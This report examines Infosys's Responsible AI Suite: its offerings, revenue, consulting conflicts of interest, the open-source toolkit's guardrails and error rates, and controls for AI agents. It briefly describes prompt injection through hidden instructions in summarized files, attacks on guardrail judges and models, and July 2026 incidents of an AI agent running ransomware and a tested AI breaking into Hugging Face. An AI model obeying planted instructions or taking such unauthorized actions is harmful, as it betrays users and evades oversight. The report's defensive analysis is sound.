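# Infosys's Responsible AI Suite: Scan, Shield and Steer

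## What the suite is and how Infosys launched it

Infosys is an Indian company, based in Bengaluru, that sells IT services and consulting to other businesses. It builds, maintains and modernizes software for banks, carmakers, telecoms firms and many others. In its results for the quarter to June 2026, *AI Revenues at 8.2% in Q1; Resilient Operating Margin of 21.1%* (2026), the company reported having more than 325,000 employees and serving clients in 59 countries. Its annual revenue had by then passed $20 billion, according to Infosys's *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%*.

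The Responsible AI Suite is a set of products and consulting services that Infosys has offered to business clients since February 2024. It is part of Infosys Topaz, the company's brand for its AI services, products and platforms. Infosys divides the suite into Scan, for finding risks; Shield, for technical safeguards; and Steer, for advice on governance. It calls this scheme AI3S.

"Responsible AI" is a loose term that businesses mostly use for building and running AI systems that treat people fairly, protect private data, resist attack and stay within the law. Infosys lists the dangers on its product page, *Responsible AI Framework for Ethical Enterprise Innovation*: bias, security threats, privacy violations, copyright infringement, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and malicious use. For example, a bank's customer chatbot could expose someone else's account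 details, or a regulator could ask the bank for records that nobody kept.

A guardrail is a check outside an AI model that screens what goes in or what comes out, and can block or change it without changing the model itself.

### The launch in February 2024

Infosys announced the suite on 27 February 2024. In the press release, Infosys (2024) argued that ethical concerns about generative AI were hindering business. It cited its own research, the Infosys Knowledge Institute's Generative AI Radar, as finding that companies worldwide saw data privacy, security, ethics and bias as their main challenges, but gave no figures. It said the suite would help clients balance innovation with ethics and "maximize their return on investments".

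Infosys's pitch was commercial from the first day. Companies were holding back on AI because they feared the risks, and Infosys would sell them the means to go ahead. In an apparently early version of the product page, Infosys called the problem a "Responsible AI Gap", meaning that companies had principles but could not turn them into action.

Infosys promised "10+ offerings" in the release but named only a few. Under Scan, it mentioned the Watchtower, which tracks new threats and legal obligations. Under Shield, it mentioned guardrails that moderate generative AI prompts and outputs. Steer would include AI strategy, legal consultation and contract reviews.

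Infosys presented its Responsible AI Office alongside the suite. This central unit was to set AI policies, standards and risk strategy, and to make sure that the products on sale kept up with changing rules.

The release included one outside endorsement, from Phil Fersht, chief executive and chief analyst of HFS Research, a firm that studies and rates IT service providers. Fersht said that responsible-AI problems were forcing many companies to slow down, and that "smart offerings" like this one "can clear the path". This is thin evidence, because it is a prediction made on launch day in the seller's own announcement, and Fersht mentioned no test of the products and no client who had used them. HFS also routinely rates Infosys, whose July 2026 results listed four HFS "Leader" ratings in other lines of business. The trade press added little. *Infosys launches responsible AI suite* (Bushell-Embling,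 2024) repeated the main points of the release six days later.

Infosys also announced a Responsible AI Coalition that would bring together startups, cloud providers and technology partners. The Coalition would also lead a working group of academics, policymakers and industry figures to help shape new industry standards. Infosys does not mention the Coalition on the current product page or in the description of the suite at the end of its *Market Scan Report* (2026), a monthly digest of AI rules and incidents from its Responsible AI Office.

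Infosys's own Coalition is easy to confuse with the Coalition for Responsible Evolution of AI (CoRE-AI), a separate body founded in India. *Google, Microsoft, Infosys, Academics, and Startups Form Coalition to Foster Responsible AI* (CDO Magazine, July 2024) reported CoRE-AI's founding, with Infosys as one of 30 participants. Infosys has also done some of what it had planned for its own Coalition by working with other organizations. It joined the AI Alliance, an outside group with working groups on AI tools and advocacy, and later agreed with a state technology society in Karnataka to offer its toolkit to local startups. Most likely, the Coalition never became a working body and Infosys pursued its aims through these other organizations. The lack of reports about the Coalition doesn't prove this, however, and the company may have folded the plan into its ordinary partnerships.

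### Five similar names

Infosys uses five names that sound alike for quite different things:

- AI3S is the scheme, a way of sorting responsible-AI work under three headings.
- The Responsible AI Suite is what Infosys sells under those headings.
- The Responsible AI Toolkit is one item in the suite. It is software, it sits under Shield, and Infosys published it as open-source code in February 2025, as Gülen (2025) reported in *Infosys launches open-source AI toolkit to strengthen responsible AI*.
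- The Responsible AI Office is a group of people.
- The internal responsible-AI framework is the set of rules and reviews that Infosys applies to its own AI projects. Infosys gave an account of its own risk practices in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure on the website of the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organization.

Infosys uses these names inconsistently. Its early product page had both "AI3S framework" and "AI3S Suite". In August 2025 it recommended AI3S as one of the "tools" a company could use to run a responsible-AI office. The current product page has "Framework" in its title but lists offerings for sale.

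This matters when Infosys claims an achievement for its "framework" or for its responsible AI in general, because evidence about one of the five may not apply to the others. A certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI, covers how an organization runs its AI work, not the software it sells.

Infosys also does not clearly separate policing from selling. The company says the offerings have helped its own move to AI, which would make it a user of its own products. Mandanna Appanderanda Nanaiah, who heads responsible AI at Infosys for the Americas, has a job that includes advisory services for customers, according to a World Economic Forum profile. The Office ends its monthly digest with the suite's catalogue.

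### The catalogue

Infosys lists twelve offerings on its product page: five under Scan, four under Shield and three under Steer. The descriptions below summarize the company's own.

| Group | Offering | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Scan | Responsible AI Watchtower | Following new rules, threats and good practice outside the client |
| Scan | Maturity and Risk Assessments | Finding risks and gaps, and planning how to close them |
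| Scan | Responsible AI Audit | Checking compliance with existing standards and regulations |
| Scan | Responsible AI Control Center | Monitoring the client's own AI systems and alerting staff |
| Scan | Regulation Readiness Consulting | Preparing for coming rules and third-party risks |
| Shield | Generative AI Guard Rails | Screening prompts and outputs |
| Shield | AI Model Security | Detecting attacks on models and responding to them |
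| Shield | Responsible AI Toolkit | Giving developers ready-made checks to build into their software |
| Shield | Responsible AI Gateway | Redesigning workflows with human review or alerts |
| Steer | Responsible AI Practice Setup | Creating an in-house practice, with policies and playbooks |
| Steer | Strategic Advisory Services | Setting strategy, oversight and escalation paths |
| Steer | AI Crisis Management | Planning for AI failures and recovery from them |

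Much of the suite is consulting, including the assessments, the audit, the regulatory advice and all of Steer. The Gateway's name suggests software, but it appears from its description to be consulting too. That leaves perhaps five items that look like software products, three of them under Shield.

The list of offerings has barely changed. An early product page, on which Infosys still counted the European Union's AI Act among "upcoming" laws, has the same twelve offerings with the same descriptions. In July 2026 Infosys listed eleven items instead of twelve because it put the assessments and the audits on a single line. It also still uses the phrase "10+ offerings" from the launch. Infosys named too few offerings in the launch release for anyone to check the whole original list, but it no longer names legal consultation and contract reviews, which it put under Steer in 2024.

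None of the twelve descriptions on the product page mentions AI agents, meaning systems that take actions by themselves. Yet in the foreword to the July 2026 digest, Syed Ahmed, the global head of the Office, writes that governance by design "is no longer sufficient" for agents. Ahmed wants a separate layer of control that governs consequential actions as they happen and that an agent cannot bypass. The stable list could still mean that Infosys got the categories right at the start, and the software behind a label can change a good deal while the label stays the same.

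### The suite in Infosys's business today

In February 2026, Infosys gave investors a new breakdown of its AI business into six areas where it expected demand: AI strategy and engineering, preparing data for AI, redesigning business processes around AI agents, using agents to modernize old software, putting AI into physical devices, and "AI Trust" (Infosys, 2026). AI Trust included risk assessment, policy design, security testing and governance. These services sound much like Scan, Shield and Steer, but Infosys did not mention AI3S in the release.

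Investor documents from the same day show that AI Trust overlaps with the suite but is wider. In the slides, *Investor AI day* (2026), Infosys gave responsible-AI risk assessment, AI policy design and AI governance services as three examples of what it sells under AI Trust. The risk assessment matches an item in Scan, and the other two match Steer. Salil Parekh, the chief executive, said in Infosys' *Investor AI Day 2026* (2026) that AI Trust includes "trust and cyber" as well as responsible AI, so cybersecurity work unrelated to the suite may count towards it. Dinesh Rao, one of the two chief delivery officers, said in another session of *Investor AI Day 2026* that trust had to run through the other five areas, and that "we want to monetize the trust for our customers".

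The company's annual report for 2025–26 uses the newer terms. In its strategy chapter, *Our Strategy*, Infosys lists AI Trust among the six areas and shows "RAI Services" as one component of Topaz, again without naming AI3S. But the Office was still using the older name in July 2026. It seems fair to treat the suite as the responsible-AI part of AI Trust, though Infosys does not say so in any of these documents.

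The suite's revenue is unknown. Infosys first disclosed its AI revenue in February 2026, according to Reuters in *Infosys reveals AI revenue share as sector faces growing disruption fears* (2026). It was 5.5 percent of total revenue in the quarter to December 2025, and Parekh made clear that this covered all six areas together. The share rose to 8.2 percent in the quarter to June 2026 and 10.5 percent in the quarter to September, according to Gandharv (2026) in *Infosys Q2 Earnings*. The September share is about $540 million of the quarter's $5.145 billion in revenue. The suite presumably accounts for some of that, but Infosys has not split the figure by area, and the total's fast growth doesn't show whether the responsible-AI business is large or small.

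Infosys also says that it works on AI with 90 percent of its 200 largest clients and has more than 4,600 AI projects under way, but neither figure is specific to the suite.

Infosys appears to sell this kind of work, often as part of a larger project. The investor slides describe a multinational food company for which Infosys built AI applications from 2023 onwards. The work includes an AI risk assessment framework and AI governance policies, along with tools for procurement and market research. Balakrishna D. R., the head of global services, says that Danske Bank wanted ChatGPT with guardrails and that Infosys built a version that now has more than 16,000 users. Infosys did not say whether either project used products from the suite. IBM's *AI at scale*, however, names both the suite and the toolkit as components of a solution that also uses watsonx.governance, IBM's AI governance product.

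If responsible-AI work is usually sold as part of larger contracts, even Infosys may find it hard to say how much revenue the suite brings in. The product page lists no prices, and in the July 2026 digest the Office gives interested readers an email address.

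## Scan and Steer: risk assessment, monitoring and advice

The suite has one public price, £194 to £966 "a unit a day", listed in the British government's online catalogue for public-sector buyers. Infosys doesn't define the unit, but a daily price with a fivefold range looks like a rate card for consultants, from junior to senior. That would fit Scan and Steer, where clients mostly pay for people's time.

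Through Microsoft's marketplace, Infosys offers prospective clients a free two-day workshop on responsible AI, with sessions on detecting bias and on uses in different industries. The first day includes a tour of the AI3S services, so the workshop also promotes Infosys's products.

### Watching laws and threats

The Responsible AI Watchtower tracks external changes in law, threats, good practice and technology. Infosys does not say whether the client gets a dashboard, alerts, a newsletter or something else. It also does not say whether anyone filters the news for the countries where the client operates and the AI systems it runs. Filtering matters more than collecting, since a bank with no business in Vietnam does not need to hear about a new Vietnamese rule.

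In its answers for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, Infosys says that its Responsible AI Office continuously scans for new risks, checks which of the company's own projects they affect, and passes fixes to the teams working on them. The Watchtower would be much more useful than a news service if it did the same for clients.

The Office's monthly Market Scan Report, which Infosys has published since at least October 2025, is the closest public example of its external monitoring. Infosys does not call these reports Watchtower output, and paying clients may get something quite different.

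The July 2026 issue has 19 pages. Infosys covers four legal and policy developments at some length, explains why each matters, and adds short notes on other countries and new standards. It then describes three incidents and draws a "governance lesson" from each. In one of them, India's Supreme Court set aside tribunal orders that relied on six court rulings invented by AI. The issue also has a guest article by two Microsoft policy directors on cooperation in AI security, news of models and research, and items on finance, biotechnology and healthcare. The last six pages are about Infosys itself.

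The news is better sourced on law than on technology. Infosys gives 40 numbered references for it. All 22 in the regulatory pages lead to official bodies or state media, while seven of the twelve in the technical pages lead to one AI news site, MarkTechPost. Infosys cites one news story for each of the three incidents.

Infosys says the newsletter is for guidance only, is not legal or regulatory advice and does not represent the company's official position. It also does not guarantee that its account of any country's rules is complete or accurate beyond the sources it cites. These cautions are normal for a free newsletter, but a client who paid for monitoring would want firmer commitments.

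The reports also don't always follow up on earlier news. In the June issue, Infosys reported that the European Parliament had voted to delay several duties under the EU's AI Act, including moving the watermarking of AI-generated content to December 2026, and that the EU Council still had to approve the delay. The July issue gives 2 August as the start date for the Act's transparency duties and does not mention the delay or the Council's decision. A company that labels AI-generated images could not tell from the two issues which date applied.

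### Assessments, audits and readiness

Infosys says its Maturity and Risk Assessments measure a client's readiness to comply with the rules, identify its risks and gaps, and produce a roadmap. It does not publish the questions, the scoring scale or the time an assessment takes. TCS, an Indian rival, discloses more about its assessment of generative AI. It names five areas, including fairness and privacy, and promises a maturity scorecard, a ranked list of gaps and risks, and recommendations with a roadmap.

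*AI's Change of Regime* (2026), a case study from Infosys's outsourcing arm, Infosys BPM, describes work for an unnamed American financial firm in the Fortune 500. The firm had sound rules for managing data but lacked rules for problems specific to AI, such as bias. After a competitive tender, it hired Infosys BPM, which brought in the Responsible AI Office.

The team read the client's AI policies and strategy and checked its practices against 72 controls, using the AI Risk Management Framework as the benchmark. This voluntary guide from NIST, the US standards agency, divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk. The team then held interviews and workshops to confirm the gaps, and gave the client ranked recommendations and a phased roadmap. After the client approved them, the same team carried them out.

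Infosys BPM reports that it found and fixed more than 20 gaps, that preparing for audits now takes half the effort, and that the firm has "77% alignment" with the NIST framework. It doesn't say whether 77% is the score before or after the fixes. If it is the final score, the firm still fell short on almost a quarter of the framework, and if it is the starting score, Infosys BPM gives no final one. It also claims "96% stakeholder consensus" without explaining how this was measured. The case study is weak evidence of how well an assessment works, though it is decent evidence of how one runs.

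Infosys' *Starter Pack for Responsible Innovation* (2026) offers developers a much simpler assessment for free. The Office wrote it for a joint British and Indian programme, and it is separate from the commercial service. A team rates its AI system on eight principles, giving three points for full alignment, two for partial and one for none. A system with 21 to 24 points is ready for deployment with routine monitoring, one with 15 to 20 needs focused repairs, and one with 14 or fewer needs major repairs before deployment.

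This scoring has an obvious flaw: a system with full marks on seven principles and no privacy safeguards scores 22 and counts as ready. Infosys warns that the tool has not been formally validated and that users should not rely on it as a definitive measure. A paid assessment should let one serious failure block a launch, but Infosys doesn't say whether its own does.

The Responsible AI Audit checks compliance with standards and regulations already in force. Infosys does not say which ones, who signs the result, or whether a regulator would accept it. *Responsible AI services*, a sales page from Infosys BPM, describes something closer to audit preparation than to an audit. It offers "audit ready evidence", including logs that reviewers can examine later.

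Regulation Readiness Consulting covers future laws and risks from a client's suppliers. On the same page, Infosys BPM describes sorting AI systems by risk level and turning legal duties into controls and documents. Someone has to interpret the law first, and a contract review is an obvious way to deal with supplier risk. But Infosys no longer lists the legal consultation and contract reviews it named at the launch, and it doesn't say whether lawyers still take part.

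### Monitoring the client's own systems

An assessment starts to go out of date when the client next changes a model, so the Responsible AI Control Center monitors systems between assessments. It uses telemetry, the data that running systems send automatically, to track whether each system complies with the rules. Infosys says it can "sense and predict violations ahead of time", alert the right people and "stage interventions".

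Prediction is the most ambitious capability Infosys claims for Scan and the least explained, with no method or accuracy figure given. Predicting that a chatbot will print an account number next week is much harder than detecting that it has just done so, which software can do fairly easily. An "intervention" could mean anything from an email to a shutdown. Infosys does have similar working software, since IBM describes dashboards and alerts in the system Infosys uses to govern its own AI, although IBM does not call it Control Center.

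*A Straw to Brick Governance Story* (Infosys BPM, 2026) describes an unnamed international financial company that first hired Infosys BPM only for guardrails, then widened the contract to include automated risk assessment and incident detection. Infosys BPM says this cut manual risk reviews by 25 to 40 percent. The range is probably an estimate, since a measurement at one client would normally give a single number.

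### Steer: who decides, and what happens when AI fails

Companies use Scan to find problems and Steer to decide who has to deal with them. Many companies haven't decided this. According to Forrester's *Responsible AI*, a collection of posts from the research firm, only 42 percent of AI decision-makers say their organization's official AI strategy includes governance.

With Responsible AI Practice Setup, Infosys helps a client build its own responsible-AI team and writes policies and playbooks for it. In the British catalogue, Infosys describes an in-house centre that acts as a governing council for AI projects, but does not say how many people the client needs or when the consultants leave. The catalogue entry excludes training, although the international financial company received workshops and training sessions. Without training, a new team could depend on its consultants for a long time.

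Strategic Advisory Services cover overall strategy, oversight and escalation paths, which set out who hears about a problem, in what order, and who may stop the system. Infosys publishes no sample, and the boundary between this service and Practice Setup is unclear.

AI Crisis Management produces protocols for responding to an AI failure and plans for recovering from it. The main uncertainty is whether Infosys staff also help during a failure or only write the plans. In the British catalogue, Infosys offers continuing support for its guardrail software but no phone, email or web chat support for users. A client should find out in advance who will help if a failure occurs.

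### An invented example: a bank's chatbot

Suppose an American bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their accounts. The example is invented, but the steps follow Infosys's descriptions.

In the assessment, the consultants ask for the bank's AI policies, its contract with the model's supplier, its test results and a list of the data that the chatbot can read. They interview staff in security, legal and customer service. They also look at developments outside the bank, and the June 2026 Market Scan Report has two relevant ones. US bank regulators were looking harder at suppliers, data governance and human oversight, including emergency kill switches. A Colorado law will also require chatbot operators, from January 2027, to make clear disclosures to users and have a protocol for suicide and self-harm, with a penalty of $5,000 per violation. It is unclear from the Office's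 summary whether that law covers a bank's service chatbot, so a lawyer would need to determine this.

The bank then receives a list of gaps:

| Gap | Why it matters | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The chatbot can open any customer's record | A malicious prompt could extract someone else's data | Restrict it to the logged-in customer's account and screen its answers |
| Nobody has the authority to switch it off | Regulators are asking about kill switches | Name an owner and a deputy |
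| The supplier can change the model without notice | Earlier test results may no longer hold | Require notice in the contract and test again |
| Staff have no plan for a customer in distress | The Colorado law may require one | Write a protocol and hand over to trained staff |

The first gap is realistic, since the Starter Pack includes a chatbot that leaked customer data in the same way. The bank closes all four gaps and launches.

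Three months later the supplier updates its model. Over a weekend, the monitoring system records a jump in blocked answers that contained account numbers. It alerts the owner, who follows the crisis plan by switching the chatbot off, sending customers to the call centre and preserving the logs. The legal team works out whether any data got through and whom the bank must tell. The chatbot stays off until it passes its tests again.

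### One firm as adviser, supplier and auditor

Infosys could sell the bank something for nearly every row of that table. This gives it a reason to find gaps that its products fill, and less reason to suggest a cheaper answer, such as a chatbot that cannot read customer records at all. If Infosys then audits the result, it is assessing its own work. It also has a wider interest in clients going ahead with AI, since its AI revenue is growing fast. Telling a client to drop a project could cost Infosys far more than it earns from the advice. These incentives can affect the advice even if everyone involved is honest.

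Both case studies show the pattern, though neither shows that it did any harm. At the American firm, the assessment led directly to a contract to carry out the recommendations. At the international company, Infosys BPM analysed the client's systems and then recommended a suite with more than 150 pre-trained models and over ten platforms, which matches Infosys's standard description of its Topaz brand. The same team tested the pilot and rolled out the product. The recommendation may well have been right, but Infosys BPM mentions no competing product or outside check.

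There is still a good case for using a single supplier. The people who find a gap already understand it, which helps when they have to fit new controls into working data systems without disrupting them, as they did at the American firm. An outside adviser may leave behind a report that nobody acts on, and when several firms share the work, each can blame the others. For a small company, three contracts may cost more than they are worth. Infosys makes a version of this argument when it advertises an "end-to-end service offering". Even an audit by the supplier is useful as a rehearsal, as long as nobody presents it as independent.

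All this supports combining the assessment with the repairs, but it is a much weaker argument for including the audit, which is worth little unless the auditor is free to fail the client. Ashish Tewari, who heads the Office for Asia-Pacific, the Middle East and India, wrote in the July 2026 issue that "self-certification is ending and independent verification is beginning".

That is too strong for most of Infosys's clients. Tewari's main example is an Illinois law that requires yearly third-party audits of large developers of frontier AI, which doesn't cover a bank that merely uses a chatbot. The other two examples are Vietnam's compliance deadlines for high-risk systems and a UN forum whose conclusions are not binding. Independent audits are still optional for most companies. But a comment on one of Anthropic's models in the same issue includes good advice for them, which is to test a model's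 safeguards independently and not rely only on the vendor's assurances. Clients could apply that advice to Infosys too.

Infosys announced in May 2024 that an outside firm, TÜV India, had certified it to ISO/IEC 42001. A client could similarly let Infosys do the assessment and the repairs and hire another firm for the audit. The client could also separate the work earlier, by taking its first advice from someone who isn't bidding for the rest. Gradient Institute's *Banking* describes a leading Australian bank that brought in the institute to help write its AI policy, through workshops with the bank's technical, legal, risk and procurement staff.

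## Shield: the technical safeguards

Infosys has published the code and documentation for the Responsible AI Toolkit, one of Shield's four items, so outsiders can examine Shield more closely than the rest of the suite. Clients can have their own engineers run the checks instead of relying on Infosys's assurances.

### Four items that overlap

Generative AI Guard Rails screen users' prompts to a generative model and the model's answers. AI Model Security is meant to counter attacks on the model itself. Infosys lists several kinds, including poisoning, where someone tampers with the data a model learns from; evasion, where someone alters an input so that the model misjudges it; and inference, where someone queries the model to work out what was in its training data. Infosys says it detects such attacks and responds "in real-time", but doesn't say what the response is.

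The toolkit is a collection of software components that developers can call from their own applications. Infosys adds human review or alerts through the Gateway, which are meant to limit the downstream damage from an AI error. For example, an insurer whose model approves claims could send every large claim to a person. However, the toolkit's documentation describes the Gateway as enforcing responsible-AI protocols throughout the AI lifecycle, which sounds more like software. Its description of Shield also omits AI Model Security.

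The toolkit includes guardrails for prompts and answers and functions for detecting attacks, so it covers at least some of what Infosys sells as Guard Rails and Model Security. Infosys doesn't explain what a paying client gets beyond the free code. My best guess is installation, tuning and support, since Infosys invites toolkit users to contact a team for help with integration.

### The toolkit and its versions

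Infosys released the toolkit in February 2025, with a press release that stands in full in AIwire's *Infosys Launches Open-Source Responsible AI Toolkit* (2025). It chose the MIT License, which lets anyone use, change and even sell the code as long as they keep the copyright and licence notice. The functions fall into five groups:

| Group | What the functions do |
|---|---|
| Security | Detect attempts to manipulate a model, simulate attacks and apply defences |
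| Safety | Detect and mask profane, toxic or obscene material |
| Privacy | Find and mask personal data in text, images, medical scans and office documents |
| Fairness | Detect stereotypes and bias, and compare how a model treats different groups |
| Explainability | Show which inputs mattered most to a result, or prompt a model to set out its reasoning |

Version 2.2.0 came out in the summer of 2025. According to Infosys' *RAI Market Scan Report* (2025), it added 12 features and three modules, bringing the total to 23 modules. One new module automates red teaming, or deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Another generates text and images with OpenAI's models, so the number of modules is a poor measure of protection.

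In July 2026, Infosys said that it had developed the new features for version 3.0.0 and would release them "soon". They include better recognition of personal data, masking of faces and signatures, and bulk safety checks on documents. Infosys also plans to fine-tune a single model to perform all the moderation checks. That could make the checks faster, but a blind spot in the model could affect all of them.

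Public interest in the code looks modest. SourcePulse's *Infosys-Responsible-AI-Toolkit*, an automated repository summary from about May 2026, listed 274 stars, which are roughly bookmarks, and a last change two months earlier. Infosys says the toolkit supports all AI models, though SourcePulse reports that it works best with Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted version of OpenAI's models, and that users of other models must adjust the configuration.

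The Responsible AI Office has also published research on explainability. *BELL* benchmarks how well language models explain their reasoning, using measures such as coherence and hallucination. *VISTA* estimates which words in a prompt matter most to a model's answer by altering the prompt and analysing the effect. Neither makes a model transparent. A model can give a coherent explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer, and Infosys concedes in the toolkit's documentation that understanding of how such models decide is "still limited".

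### From prompt to answer

Infosys recommends checking text both before and after it reaches the language model. The steps below combine its guide for businesses, *How LLM guardrails safeguard your enterprise AI journey*, with its documentation for the toolkit's guardrails, *Moderation Layer*.

1. A user sends a prompt. The software detects the language and can translate the prompt into English.
2. The request checks look for attempts to manipulate the model, forbidden topics, toxic or profane language, and personal data.
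3. If the prompt fails, the system blocks it, refuses to answer or asks the user to rephrase. Otherwise the prompt goes to the model.
4. The model writes an answer.
5. The response checks look again for personal data, forbidden topics, and toxic or profane language. They also measure whether the answer is relevant and readable, and whether the model refused the request.
6. The user receives the answer if it passes. If it fails, the system can block it, remove part of it, add a warning or send the request to a safer process.

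The second check is useful because the model can give a harmful answer to a harmless question. For example, when a customer asks about "my last payment", the model might reply with another customer's payment.

Infosys omits manipulation checks from the response stage of its model-based guardrails, reasoning that the model's answer may not contain such attacks. This is reasonable when a person reads the answer, but riskier when the answer is fed to another AI system, which might follow instructions buried in it.

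Documents pose a similar problem. In their guest article for the July 2026 Market Scan Report, Hector de Rivoire and Nicholas Butts of Microsoft warn that an assistant could follow malicious instructions hidden in a file it is asked to summarize. Infosys says its injection check screens the "input prompt" but doesn't say whether that includes files the system retrieves by itself. A client could check this with a simple test.

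### Two kinds of guardrail

Infosys offers two ways to run the checks. In a template-based guardrail, a language model evaluates the text by following written instructions, such as a description of what counts as a biased request. In a model-based guardrail, a specialized classifier gives the text a score, and the text fails if the score crosses a threshold.

| | Template-based | Model-based |
|---|---|---|
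| Cost | Higher, especially with a model hosted by another company | Lower |
| Delay | Longer, because a language model must evaluate the text | Shorter |
| Strength | Can weigh intent and apply a policy written in plain language | Fast screening, including for specialized fields |
| Typical failure | Misreads the policy, or falls for the text it is judging | Misses rare or new cases unlike its training data |

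The cost, delay and strengths in the table, and the weakness of classifiers, follow Infosys's guide. Infosys says less about how template-based guardrails fail. It warns that language models treat data and instructions alike, so malicious content can pass as valid guidance. The judge in a template-based guardrail is itself a language model, so an attacker could try to manipulate it with a hostile prompt too.

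The guide also gives the wrong reason for calling model-based guardrails probabilistic. Infosys says they predict the next word, but a classifier predicts a category. The language model in a template-based guardrail does predict the next word, and neither kind of guardrail offers certainty.

Infosys suggests using templates to check the request, where intent matters most, and classifiers to check the response, where speed matters more. A client can also run both kinds of check at both stages. Running them in parallel shortens the wait, but the client still pays for each one.

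A client that chose only one kind of guardrail for its price could lose a protection it needed, because Infosys's documentation lists the privacy, profanity and toxicity checks only under model-based guardrails and the fairness check only under template-based ones. The template-based list also includes checks for grammar, fluency and politeness, which may improve a chatbot's writing but won't stop a data leak.

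### An ID number in a prompt

An employee of an Indian bank who asks a chatbot to draft a letter might paste in a customer's name and Aadhaar number, the 12-digit identity number that the Indian government issues to residents.

The privacy check finds two items of personal data in the prompt, the name and the Aadhaar number. It compares them with the list of items the bank has chosen to block, which includes Aadhaar numbers but not names, because letters need names. The prompt therefore fails, and the system displays a request to rephrase it. The employee deletes the number and resubmits the prompt, which now reaches the model. The bank could also have used the toolkit's masking function to hide the number.

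The same check runs on the draft letter. This matters if the chatbot can look up records, because the model could insert a number the employee never typed.

A pass means only that the software found nothing on the bank's list. If the bank had forgotten to list Aadhaar numbers, the software could have detected the number and still let it through. It could also miss a number typed in an unusual format, or misclassify a 12-digit order number as an ID.

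The order of the steps can also expose private data. Clients can choose Google or Azure for translation, which Infosys says happens before the other processing. If the employee wrote in Hindi, the Aadhaar number would apparently go to the translation service before the privacy check could stop it. A template-based check that used another company's hosted model would also send that company the whole prompt. A bank that must keep ID numbers on its own systems would have to mask them before either step.

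### How often the checks are wrong

Infosys gives no error rates for these checks in its documentation, its guide or its product pages. It says it has "thoroughly tested" the toolkit and calls the beta tests with startups, clients, universities and government bodies "a resounding success", but it provides no results. No independent test of the guardrails appears to be public. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the toolkit, but the OECD states that it does not vet or endorse the tools there, and nobody had submitted a use case for this one.

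Other developers publish such figures. Infosys reported in its August 2025 digest that GovTech, Singapore's government technology agency, had raised the F1 score of its LionGuard guardrail from 58.4 to 87 percent. The F1 score combines the share of harmful texts that a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct.

An invented example shows why both shares matter. Out of 100,000 prompts, 500 break the rules, and the filter catches 95 percent of those but wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest.

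| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts that break the rules | 475 | 25 | 500 |
| Harmless prompts | 1,990 | 97,510 | 99,500 |
| All prompts | 2,465 | 97,535 | 100,000 |

Only about 19 percent of the flags are correct (475 of 2,465), and the rest stop users who did nothing wrong. A seller could still truthfully advertise that this filter catches 95 percent of violations. False alarms outnumber correct flags because harmless prompts are so much more common than violations.

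The client can make the filter less strict. If the filter then caught 80 percent of violations and wrongly flagged 0.4 percent of harmless prompts, it would catch 400 violations and raise 398 false alarms. About half its flags would be right, but it would miss 100 violations instead of 25. A hospital and a retailer might reasonably choose different settings, and neither can choose well without knowing the filter's error rates on its own prompts. Infosys calls its thresholds for detecting manipulation "dynamic" but doesn't explain how they change.

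False alarms also affect the human review that Infosys offers through the Gateway. At five minutes each, the original 2,465 flags would take a reviewer about 205 hours. Reviewers who find that most flags are wrong may start approving them without much thought.

Infosys's advice to log the outcomes, study the misses and refine the checks is sound. A client could also test the toolkit before launch on a few thousand of its own prompts, labeled by people. Because the code is open source, the client can do this without Infosys's help.

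### A "sentient" layer and an elevator inspection

On its product page, Infosys calls its Guard Rails a "sentient moderation layer", but the documentation describes nothing that can feel or perceive. The word may be a slip for "sentinel". The profanity check counts rude words and compares the count with a limit. The text-quality check assigns the answer a school grade. Other checks use classifiers or written instructions for a language model. These techniques are ordinary and useful.

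The documentation has stranger errors. In the version of 24 February 2026, Infosys described the "Evaluator Check" as a review of requests for elevator inspections, repairs and maintenance. The mistake continues in the next two entries. Under "Advanced Jailbreak Check", Infosys assumed that "elevator check" was a typo, then guessed that the check might look for weak passwords. Under "Random Noise Check", it described a procedure in which "random elevators are checked for unusual noises".

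Someone most likely misspelled "evaluator", asked a chatbot to explain the term and pasted in the reply without reading it. Elsewhere on the page, Infosys writes that its guardrails "likely involve" a system for comparing responses, though as their maker it should know whether they do.

Infosys may have corrected the text since February. The error is in the documentation, and the three checks themselves may work. But a developer could not learn from this page what the checks do, and would have to read the code or experiment. The error also suggests that Infosys, which sells human review of AI output, did not review the page carefully before publishing it.

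### Agents need more than text checks

The guardrails were designed for prompts and answers, but an AI agent can also send emails, change files or move money. This is why Syed Ahmed called in July 2026 for a separate control layer. Agents make decisions while they run, and can even create other agents, so rules written before launch cannot cover everything they might try.

Ahmed cites two incidents from that month. In one, an AI agent carried out a ransomware attack. In the other, AI that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The break-in involved about 17,600 actions, too many for a human reviewer to approve one at a time.

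Infosys's existing guardrails check text rather than actions. An instruction for an AI agent to pay a supplier $10,000 contains no insult, forbidden topic or ID number, so it could pass every content check. Whether the agent should make the payment depends on who authorized it, what the limit is and whether the supplier is genuine. A control layer could check those facts just before the agent pays.

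Ahmed's proposal only partly avoids the problem with fixed rules, because someone would still have to decide in advance which actions count as consequential. But it does make the problem easier. For example, a bank can cap an agent's payments without predicting every way the agent might try to make one.

A survey by the IT company Cognizant gives Ahmed's view some support. *Indian IT firms develop AI agent controls as security concerns rise* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports that 83 percent of respondents had suffered an AI-related security incident within two years. Among organizations that reported best-in-class performance in a single area, such as guardrails or detection, the figure was still 67 to 78 percent. The evidence is weak, because the organizations rated themselves and Cognizant sells security services, but it fits the idea that one good safeguard isn't enough.

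Infosys said at launch that the toolkit was compatible with agentic systems, which is a much smaller claim than saying it can control what agents do. None of the features announced for version 3.0.0 is a control layer like the one Ahmed describes. Its rivals are already selling something closer. According to Dhruvaraj, TCS has won a contract to build a global insurer an AI platform with a "control tower" for both in-house and third-party agents. It is unclear whether Infosys has released an equivalent since July 2026.

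## Infosys's own AI governance and research as selling points

Infosys tells clients that the suite has helped its own move to AI. If so, Infosys has had the chance to find the products' faults on its own projects first. But it gives no figures for its own use, such as how many projects the products screened or what problems they found.

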